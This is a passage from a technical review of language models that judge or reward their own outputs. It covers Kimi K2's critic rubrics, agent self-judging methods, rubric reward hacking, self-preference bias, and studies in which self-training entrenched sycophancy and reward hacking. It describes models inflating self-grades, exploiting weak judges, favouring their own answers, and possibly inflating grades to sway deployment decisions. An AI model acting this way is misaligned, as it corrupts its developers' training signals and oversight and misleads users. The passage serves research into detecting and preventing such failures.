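Making the reward for a grade independent of the grade's value removes one incentive to inflate it, but doesn't reward accuracy. If a rating is rewarded only for being a valid number, the model can rate every answer 9, or rate answers by their tone, and still earn full credit for the rating. DeepSeekMath-V2 gave its prover an incentive to be accurate by rewarding self-assessments that matched a trained verifier's scores.

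The scale can also change during training. The same weights write the answers and the ratings, so a model that has become a Party loyalist also rates answers like one. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges trained to have different characters scored identical stories differently. An 8 at step 50 may therefore mean something different from an 8 at step 600, and a rising average rating can reflect better answers, a more generous rater or both.

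Some of this drift is harmless to training, since GRPO's advantages don't change if the model rates every answer one point higher. Drift does damage when it changes which answer gets the highest rating. A persona could rate answers in its own voice higher, and training on those ratings would then strengthen the persona. Garg found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own character or model family, which is mildly reassuring. But even a slight preference could matter over 600 updates, especially when GRPO magnifies small differences in rating.

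The ratings may also become less informative as training goes on. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) makes this argument about majority voting, where a narrower policy produces a poorer reward signal. In the extreme case, the model gives all 16 answers a 9, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

A model's own rewards can mislead its training even when it has no incentive to inflate them, because it can be wrong about which answers are correct. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* studies models that learn reasoning from their own rewards. It attributes the problem to noise in those rewards, their close link with the model's own predictions, and an imbalance in which wrong answers gain more credit than right ones lose.

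### Do these results apply to larger models?

When a model's own grade is its reward and nothing checks that grade, a model of any size has an incentive to inflate it, and one that learns faster should discover this sooner. That part of Africa and Ting's result probably carries over to larger models. Their particular numbers would probably change, since a stronger model would write better summaries, and higher accuracy leaves less room for inflation.

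Their more hopeful finding, that separating the grade from the reward reduces inflation, is less certain to hold. They limit the claim to models of current scale and warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades for another reason, such as to influence whether its developers deploy it. Neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Mistral-7B is a good test of that worry, since low inflation in a small model doesn't rule it out in a large one.

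The personas are even harder to extrapolate. The 2-billion-parameter model named a valid number for fewer than a third of its answers, so its ratings were very noisy, and that noise may have caused much of the variety between runs. A larger model with steadier ratings might develop a similar persona in every run. It might also have more detailed preferences about what to become, which would make asking it to shape itself a more meaningful request.

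Effects of reinforcement learning may not carry over even between models trained in broadly similar ways. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a way to detect *reward seekers*, models that learn to pursue whatever produces their reward instead of the intended task. The method is to fine-tune checkpoints from different stages of training on invented documents about what the grader likes and what some other authority likes, then track whose preferences the model follows. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated this on Olmo 3, an open model trained with verifiable rewards, and did not find the reported effect. One failed replication doesn't overturn the original result, but it does show that even a carefully measured change in one model's reward seeking is a poor basis for predicting another's. The Qwen runs used one small model and an uncontrolled design, so they are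 an even weaker basis for prediction.

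## Self-judging in large open models and software agents

In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot used verifiable rewards for mathematics, logic puzzles and code. For creative writing and open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer, K2 judged its own work. Unlike the small Qwen models that rated their own answers from 0 to 9, K2 had criteria to apply and a means of correcting its ratings.

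### Kimi K2's actor and critic

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the model's technical report, calls the model the actor when it answers and the critic when it judges. K2 first learned to judge during supervised fine-tuning, from a mix of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the actor writes several answers to a prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing them in pairs.

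The critic uses three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics ask for clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. The two prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. One bans opening with praise for the user or the question, and the other bans any sentence explaining why the answer is good. Some of the small Qwen models learned a similar kind of self-praise. Moonshot's data team wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its "internal priors", so the written rules don't fully determine the ranking.

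Moonshot keeps retraining the critic, which scores K2's outputs, on K2's attempts at tasks with checkable answers and the results of those attempts. Suppose K2 writes two solutions to an equation, a well-presented one that is wrong and a clumsy one that is right. The known answer shows which one the critic should prefer, so this training works against any habit of favoring presentation over correctness.

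The design relies on such corrections carrying over to essays and advice, where nobody supplies the right verdict. This transfer seems plausible for general faults, such as overlooking a contradiction, and less plausible for matters of taste. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier depended less on such transfer because it was trained on mathematicians' marks for the kind of proof it later judged.

K2 did only some of the scoring itself. Moonshot trained a separate judge to find factual claims unsupported by the text K2 was working from, and added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. People also supplied a good deal of the training material, including rubrics, expert-annotated questions and hand-picked examples of good answers.

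### The update rule

In each iteration, the previous policy π_old writes K answers to a prompt. Training then minimises the average, over those answers, of

( r(x,y) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π(y|x)/π_old(y|x) ) )²

Here r̄ is the average reward of the K answers, and τ corresponds to β. The expression is zero when the log-ratio equals (r − r̄)/τ. With τ = 1, an answer whose reward is 0.5 above average should become e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. An answer with an average reward should keep its old probability.

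Expanding the square shows where the penalty for movement comes from. Write A for r − r̄ and L for the log-ratio. The term A² doesn't depend on the new policy, so training can ignore it. Dividing the rest by 2τ leaves

−A·L + (τ/2)·L²

The first term rewards the policy for making above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The second penalises any change in an answer's log-probability in proportion to the square of the change. For small changes, the average of L²/2 is approximately the KL divergence between the two policies, so the rule behaves much like the usual objective with a KL coefficient of τ.

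The reference is always the previous policy, so the penalty doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model. *Kimi K2* describes two other restraints. An added supervised loss on the hand-picked examples discourages forgetting. Each type of task has a token budget, and answers that exceed it are cut off and penalised. The budget also guards against a self-judge's bias toward length.

### Overconfidence from the rubrics

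The Kimi team concede that their rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. The rules discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and the critic ranks a single clear recommendation above a discussion of several possibilities, so K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. Neither of the two published prescriptive rules mentions hedging, so either the published list is incomplete or the critic applies the rules more broadly than their wording suggests.

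Retraining the critic on verifiable tasks probably won't stop it from marking down disclaimers, since mathematics problems with definite answers seldom call for them. The retraining can correct a critic that misjudges correctness, but here the critic is correctly following rubrics that ask for the wrong thing.

K2 had a win rate of 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, which a language model judges, compared with 72.8% for the best of six rivals. In July 2025 it was also the top open model, and fifth overall, on a public leaderboard where users vote without knowing which model wrote which answer. These results reflect K2's whole training process, so we can't tell from them how much the self-critique contributed. They also measure preference, and voters may like confident answers for the same reasons the critic does.

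### DeepSeek-V4: one model for both jobs

DeepSeek-V4 (2026) also has the policy judge its own answers on tasks that are hard to verify. The policy serves as its own *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out an assessment instead of only producing a number. Training improves its judging as well as its answering.

As in Yuan's loop, better reasoning can improve both answering and judging, but a false belief can also affect both the answer and its score. Much therefore depends on how training decides which verdicts are right. Verdicts from people or from checkable tasks would give the judge an external standard, which SERL's reward for consistent verdicts did not provide.

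### Software agents: a small bonus on top of test results

A software agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, searching files, editing them and running code. Its reward is usually 1 if the final patch passes the project's tests and 0 if it fails. When every attempt at a task fails, the rewards provide no training signal for group-based methods such as GRPO, even if one attempt found the faulty function and another never opened the right file.

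Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe behavioural self-rewarding in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*. The policy makes eight attempts at a task, and tests sort them into passes and failures. The current policy then compares pairs of failed attempts, decides which attempt in each pair shows better debugging, and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong.

The judge receives the bug report and a condensed record of each attempt, which includes the agent's actions but not its private reasoning. It also receives the correct patch, which the acting policy never sees. The scores therefore rely partly on outside information, much as they did when Ackermann and colleagues gave their judge the right answers.

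A weighted Bradley–Terry model turns the preferences into a score for each attempt. The software standardises these scores within the group and sets those within half a standard deviation of the average to zero. It converts the rest into numbers q between −1 and 1 that sum to zero, and the reward is

R = 1 for a pass, and R = 0.15·q for a failure

The scores in this example, in which four of the eight attempts fail, are invented.

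| Attempt | Tests | Standardised score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any passing attempt | Pass | – | 1.00 |
| A | Fail | +1.34 | +0.15 |
| B | Fail | +0.19 | 0 |
| C | Fail | −0.67 | −0.05 |
| D | Fail | −0.86 | −0.10 |

A passing attempt scores at least 1 and a failed attempt at most 0.15, so the judge can never rank a failure above a pass. The method can also adjust the rewards of passing attempts, but this brought no further benefit.

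The bonus stays small because the training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing by the standard deviation. If the four failures above were the whole group, attempt A would get an advantage of 0.20. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would raise this to about 1.6. A correct answer gets only slightly more under GRPO when two of eight attempts are correct, so the judge would have nearly as much influence as the tests.

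Even with a small bonus, training could in principle favour behaviour that passes less often. In an extreme case, failed attempts in one debugging style always get the full bonus and those in another always get the full penalty. If the first style passes 20% of the time, its average reward is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.32. If the second passes 35% of the time, its average is 0.35 − 0.65 × 0.15 = 0.25. The first style earns more, although it fixes fewer bugs. A real judge would be less one-sided, but its accuracy still matters.

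### Results for behavioural self-rewarding

Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Model and training length | Test results only | With self-judging |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| 14 billion parameters, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| 32 billion parameters, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

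The gains are modest but appeared in every setting, including two other benchmarks. Self-judging added about 20% to the smaller model's training time. Training for 270 steps with self-judging beat 400 steps without it, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Random bonuses of the same size didn't help, leaving accuracy at 30.9%. The result for the 32-billion-parameter model is the least certain, because its 1.1-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the baseline's three test runs. Those runs all used a single trained checkpoint, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

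Every ten steps, Wu and colleagues checked the judge by having a newer Kimi model, K2.5, repeat 200 of its comparisons. The average F1 score for agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, where random choices would get about 0.5, and it fell somewhat towards the end of training. As with the frozen judge that could only scale a majority vote by a few per cent, a mediocre judge seems able to help when something more reliable sets most of the reward. Wu and colleagues used no KL penalty, and adding one lowered performance.

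### StraTA: an agent that flags its own wasted steps

Behavioural self-rewarding gives one score to a whole attempt, which doesn't show which steps were useful. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the agent judge individual steps. The agent writes a short strategy before acting. Afterwards, it reviews the attempt and flags the steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped complete the task. Each flagged step has 0.1 subtracted from its reward, while success earns up to 1. The agent receives no reward for the judging.

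The agent's judgments agreed with GPT-5.5's on 72.6% of steps before training and on 90.1% after 50 training steps. Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that self-judging became more reliable. Part of the rise is probably due to GPT-5.5 finding fault with a smaller share of steps. If flagged steps are the positive class, the published precision and recall imply that this share fell from about 62% to 31%. Agreement with GPT-5.5 would then have risen from 38% to 69% even for a judge that never flagged anything. The F1 score, which also treats GPT-5.5 as correct but ignores steps that neither model flagged, rose less, from 77.1% to 84.9%.

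The effect of self-judging on performance varied with the task and the size of the penalty. Xue and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Added to a technique for choosing varied strategies, self-judging raised success on ALFWorld from 87.9% to 88.6% and on WebShop from 64.6% to 73.4%. Increasing the penalty for a flagged step from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced WebShop success to 61.8%, below the score without self-judging.

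But StraTA still divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, which magnifies even a small penalty. So when every attempt under a strategy fails, almost all of the training signal can come from the agent's own judgments.

Xue and colleagues checked for reward hacking by having GPT-5.5 inspect 200 attempts in each environment for agents that only appeared to follow their strategy. It flagged 1.5% of attempts on ALFWorld and 3% on WebShop as suspected deception, and confirmed none. StraTA also keeps a KL penalty to a reference policy.

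### S³Gym: self-judging without outcomes

Success in the environment set most of the reward in these systems. *S³Gym* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance and other groups, tests agents that must rely on their own scores. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, played seven text-based games. With each move, the model estimated the immediate reward, while the software recorded the true reward and kept it hidden. Scoring a move this way is harder than reviewing a finished attempt because the model has not yet seen what the move does.

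The table covers more than 116,000 moves and shows how often the model was right about whether a move would earn a positive reward.

| Game | Correct | Expected a reward, got none | Got a reward, expected none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-based puzzle | 49.6% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Trust Evolution | 66.5% | 29.1% | 4.4% |
| Minesweeper | 82.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Nullify (arithmetic) | 82.7% | 17.0% | 0.4% |
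| Tetris | 84.6% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Snake | 87.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88.1% | 3.2% | 8.7% |

The models did worst where the reward depended on an opponent's hidden strategy or on the exact positions of several pieces. The higher figures are partly due to the many moves that earn nothing, which are easy to judge. In Plants vs. Zombies, the models usually predicted correctly whether a move would earn a reward, but their estimates of its size were far off.

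*S³Gym* found almost no correlation (−0.01) between the accuracy of a model's scores and its improvement at the next test. Each test had only three games, so noise could hide a real but weak link. The paper found no sign that accurate scores were enough to improve play, since a model must also turn them into a better strategy.

In a separate experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to play games by supervised fine-tuning on its own attempts, with the moves to keep or correct chosen using the scores it gave them. It improved substantially at Trust Evolution, a game of repeated cooperation and betrayal, but didn't improve in three games. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round of training and stayed there. Poor self-judging could be the cause, but the model also practised under easier rules than in the test.

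### How policies exploit rubric judges

Rubrics like K2's divide a vague goal, such as a good answer, into specific points that seem easier to judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable this kind of judging remains when a policy is trained on the resulting scores. The judge was a separate frozen model, so this isn't self-reward, but a policy that grades itself against rubrics could have the same problems.

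They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers with the same criteria but did not influence training.

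With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the exploitation by calculating what share of the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, were rejected by all three panel members.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
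| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, the panel considered most of the credit the policy had newly learned to get undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept its gains. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at a similar rate. The KL coefficient of 0.01 used in the runs didn't prevent this exploitation.

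The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as recommending a test without saying when to have it. They credited claims that an answer implied but never made, and they accepted answers that were only on the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge may therefore reduce these errors without removing their causes.

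### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Checking every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. The policy first writes answers with the criteria in its prompt. The software then calculates how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the criteria:

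Δ = average log-probability per token without the criteria − the same with them

If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the criteria. Apart from sampling error and the adjustment for length, −Δ is the KL divergence from the policy with the criteria to the policy without them.

The gap moves toward zero while the policy is learning to meet the rubrics, and stalls or reverses when the policy is mainly learning to fool the judge. In all four main runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training score did not help in deciding when to stop training, because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

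The method works because the policy could already write good answers when it was given the criteria. In medicine, the untrained model with the criteria scored 0.75 with the panel, higher than the policy trained with the weak judge ever scored without them. The gap would probably stop being useful if engineers used it as a reward, since it would then be another confidence measure the policy could exploit.

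### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also meet a rubric's criteria while its answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions using the strong judge, then had the three panel models compare it with the model it started from. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not.

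The trained policy's answers scored about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but nearly three points lower for conciseness, about one lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual accuracy. The rubrics help to explain this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics' weighting and the scores as a correlation, because they did not retrain the policy with differently weighted rubrics.

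K2's rubrics call for brevity and forbid flattery, which should limit some of these problems, but they also discourage disclaimers that are sometimes needed. The stopping signal wouldn't detect either fault, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, including the rubric's errors. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the starting model when judging without the rubrics.

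## Self-reward when the model's judgment is biased or misaligned

When a rubric rewards the wrong things, as in the medical experiment, people can read it and correct it. A self-judging model also relies on standards that nobody wrote down. If those standards are wrong, the model can apply them accurately and consistently and still make itself worse. Researchers have studied this in judges that favour their own answers, and in models deliberately taught to misbehave before producing their own training data.

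### Self-preference bias

*Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure this bias, because a strong model's answers often are better.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate justified self-preference from bias. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B's answer was correct in 97% of the cases where it preferred its own. But when its answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

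Both figures can be true because the model is seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it picks its own answer in 95 of those 96. It also picks its own answer in 86% of the other four pairs, or about 3.4 of them. It then picks its own answer about 98.4 times and is right to do so in 95 of them, or 97%. The few cases where it wrongly picks its own answer matter most for self-reward, because they are the mistakes that training is supposed to correct.

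Models that solved more problems were also better judges overall, but they tended to favor their own wrong answers more often, especially in mathematics and general knowledge. They did this less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

Open-ended questions have no answer key. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The bias is

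bias = (how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders) − (how often it picks a given answer in both orders when neither is its own)

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, picking its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4% (+30.7 points). At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2% (−22.9 points).

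Yang and colleagues found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Thirteen models could reliably identify the better answer when the gap in quality was large. Six of these favoured themselves by more than eight points, four favoured others by more than eight, and three stayed within eight points either way. These results don't support a general trend, although the paper's introduction claims that stronger models often have a larger bias.

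The measurement also has weaknesses. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the margin that defined equal quality. The baseline also corrects for less than the paper claims. It treats both answers in a pair alike, so it should equal half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but not for a judge that favors long answers and also writes them.

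### Vanity or uncertainty?

A judge might choose its own bad answer just because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge chooses both equally often, it has no preference for itself. On average, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions explained 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

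The remainder was larger in bigger models. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions.

| Parameters | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

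The smallest model was practically guessing. The largest made far fewer errors, but more than half of its remaining preference for worse answers was specific to answers it had written itself.

Newer models still show the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, rank their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Using a related model as the judge may not reduce the bias much. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, and found that the judge favoured the related model in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models.

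In most self-reward systems, however, every candidate answer comes from the policy, so a fixed bonus for the policy's own answers cancels out. The bias does harm if the bonus is larger for the policy's most typical answers, because training then makes those answers even more likely. This happens in the theoretical model of Fu and colleagues, where an answer's reward is its log-probability. The bias can also do harm when the policy's answers compete with outside ones, since the judge may reject outside answers that the policy could learn from.

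Training makes a wrong answer more likely if it earns a high score, whether that score came from the model's bias toward its own answers or from its uncertainty.

### Training misaligned models on their own labels

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) asked what happens when a model with a known fault helps to train itself. They fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults.

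| Fault | Fine-tuning data | Average rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | 77.6% |
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 examples of gaming harmless tests | 76.1% |
| Spurious correlation | About 2,000 restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambience went with praise | 40.3% |
| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 examples of subtly risky financial advice | 18.0% |

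The sycophantic models never saw a wrong answer confirmed during this training, but they learned to agree and then agreed with wrong answers in the test. *Emergent misalignment* is when narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Here, a GPT-4o judge checked for harmful answers to 56 open-ended questions, mostly unrelated to finance.

Each faulty model then went through *consistency training*, a family of methods that train a model to agree with itself without human labels. Five of the seven methods fine-tune the model on answers it has produced:

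- Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three answers.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways and has a small ranking model choose one.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in another format.
- Self-refinement has the model rewrite its first draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its answer.

The other two methods, BCT and ACT, train the model to react to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue. BCT compares the model's outputs on the two prompts, and ACT compares its internal activations.

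### What the self-rewarding models learned from

In the self-rewarding version, the model writes one answer to each prompt and scores it from 0 to 5 using a rubric for the task. The software puts the score in front of the answer, as in "[Score: 4]", and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the whole text.

This is supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. An answer that scored 0 counts as much as one that scored 5, so the score never acts as a reward. Africa and Mani cite Yuan's loop as the basis for their method, but that loop trained on the difference between high- and low-scoring answers. They also don't describe a KL term. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a faulty model learns from its own scored answers, but it doesn't directly test KL-constrained self-reward.

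The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. It also includes two simpler methods for comparison, each applied to four of the five models. One trains on a single unscored answer per prompt, and the other trains on answers chosen by an outside reward model.

| Fault | Self-rewarding | Self-rewarding runs in which the fault shrank | Unscored answers | Outside reward model |
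|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +6.0 | 6 of 25 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Reward hacking | −1.5 | 10 of 25 | −7.1 | −6.2 |
| Spurious correlation | −2.7 | 15 of 25 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Emergent misalignment | −1.9 | 17 of 25 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

Sycophancy grew under self-rewarding, while the other faults shrank slightly or stayed about the same. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points for sycophancy. None of the four self-rewarding results was significant after correcting for the study's 28 comparisons. Across all seven methods, the rise in sycophancy was highly significant. But that test is based only on how often a fault shrank, so it treats a run with no change the same as one where the fault grew.

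One model seems to account for most of the average rise in sycophancy. Across the five methods that train on the model's own answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 in the version trained to follow instructions. The average change over all five models was about 4.1 points. If these figures come from the same runs, the other three models rose by an average of about 0.3 points.

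As a side effect, self-rewarding also made the faulty models comply more with harmful requests. They had almost never complied before, scoring 0.003 on the StrongREJECT benchmark, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more compliance. After self-rewarding, the average was 0.136, and nearly every run showed some increase. One passage in the paper's appendix mistakenly describes this as an improvement in safety.

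### Why sycophancy grew

Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increases misbehaviour if higher scores go with more of it, and reduces misbehaviour if they go with less. Suppose 60% of a model's answers flatter the user and the judge always prefers flattery. The highest-scoring of four answers is then flattering unless all four are honest, which happens 2.6% of the time, so 97.4% of the training data is flattering. If the scores are unrelated to flattery, the figure stays at 60%.

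In most of their measurements, scores were nearly unrelated to misbehaviour, with rates differing by less than ten points between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Selection therefore can't explain most of the misbehaviour. They suggest that the cause is a general shift in the kind of text the model learns from, and that scoring or selection adds to sycophancy in particular, because training on unscored answers didn't increase it. This explanation is tentative, because the self-rewarding version involved no selection and didn't differ significantly from the unscored version.

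A separate test with Llama 3.1 8B let the self-judge choose among several answers. Training on a single answer cut reward hacking by 22%, apparently relative to the starting rate. Training on the best of eight answers did not reduce it, and training on the best of 16 reduced it by 7%. In this small test, relying more on the faulty model's own scores did not help.

Sycophantic answers also followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Africa and Mani think training for consistency tends to preserve stable behavior and disrupt erratic behavior.

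### Can a KL constraint protect a misaligned model?

A KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, even when that model is biased. Suppose a reference model agrees with users' wrong answers 78% of the time, close to the average for the sycophantic models. The formula for the KL-constrained optimum then gives these rates of agreement after training.

| What the scorer prefers | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
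|---|---|---|
| Agreement, by 0.5 points | 85% | 99.8% |
| Neither | 78% | 78% |
| Correction, by 0.5 points | 68% | 2.3% |

A large β limits both how much worse the model gets and how much training can repair it. If the scorer doesn't distinguish between agreeing and correcting, no value of β reduces the fault.

When the reference model already shows a fault most of the time, the KL penalty can be larger for removing the fault than for making it worse. Raising agreement from 78% to 99% takes 0.21 nats of KL divergence, while lowering it from 78% to 10% takes 1.06 nats.

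A KL penalty can protect a model if the reference model is from before the fault developed. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to suppress emergent misalignment during fine-tuning on bad data. But a little further training without the penalty can bring the misalignment back. The penalty also made it harder for models to learn harmless tasks that differed from what they already did.

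The closest experiment on resetting the reference comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, blissful tone, and then trained it with DPO for several rounds. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This setup imitates a judge that always favours the model's newest style, although no judge scored the answers.

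When each round started from the latest model and used it as the reference, both traits grew over the rounds, in some runs to an extreme. Most answers stayed coherent, although sentences got much shorter. When each round instead started from the original model and used that as the reference, the traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second round.

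This agrees with the earlier calculation that resetting the reference removes the limit on total drift. But the second design restored both the original weights and the original reference, so it doesn't show how much the KL term contributed. The design also requires a model from before the trait appeared, because returning to a model that already has the trait wouldn't remove it.

Imitation without preferences was less dangerous. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the original model on its successor's answers, traits usually persisted or faded. They rarely grew, and the growth was easily disrupted. In one case, optimism grew when the first round used 24 examples but almost vanished with 26.

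### Can a model extend its own standards?

Defenders of self-judging argue that people can label only a tiny share of the situations a model will face, but a model that already has good standards can apply them to far more, including ones no labeller thought of. In Anthropic's experiment with ethical advice, for example, training on answers Claude had rewritten itself also improved its behaviour in quite different scenarios.

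The entrenchment study offers some support for this view. Africa and Mani point out that earlier researchers had used BCT and ACT to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Those models usually answered honestly when the prompt contained no misleading cue, so training spread the honest behaviour to prompts with one. In the deliberately sycophantic models, BCT and ACT raised sycophancy by an average of 10.0 and 18.8 points, because the answers they spread were often sycophantic.

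Critics reply that the judge shares the policy's blind spots. Repeated attempts can expose a careless arithmetic error, which often changes from one attempt to the next, but an error in values may never vary. Suppose a model has learned that reassuring people is kinder than correcting them. Every time the software repeats the test, the model reassures a user who has misread a medical result and gives itself full marks. The reward is high and the verdicts agree, so the training records contain no sign of a problem.

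The evidence for shared blind spots is strongest where answers can be checked. In a mathematics test by Chen and colleagues, when Qwen2.5-72B had to choose between its own wrong answer and a correct one, it chose its own 86% of the time. Values have no equivalent answer key, so the extent of shared blind spots about them is much less certain.

An independent judge only partly solves the problem. When an outside reward model scored the answers in the entrenchment study, sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs, although its average increase was small. The reward model could choose only among answers the faulty model had written, and it may also have favoured agreement with the user, as reward models fitted to human preferences often do.

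The defenders' argument depends on the model being well aligned at the start, which the model's own scores can't establish. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before this kind of training and testing for misbehaviour afterwards, on a model of the size developers intend to use. In their results, reward hacking fell on average in the smaller models, but in ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models it rose by an average of 23 points and never fell.
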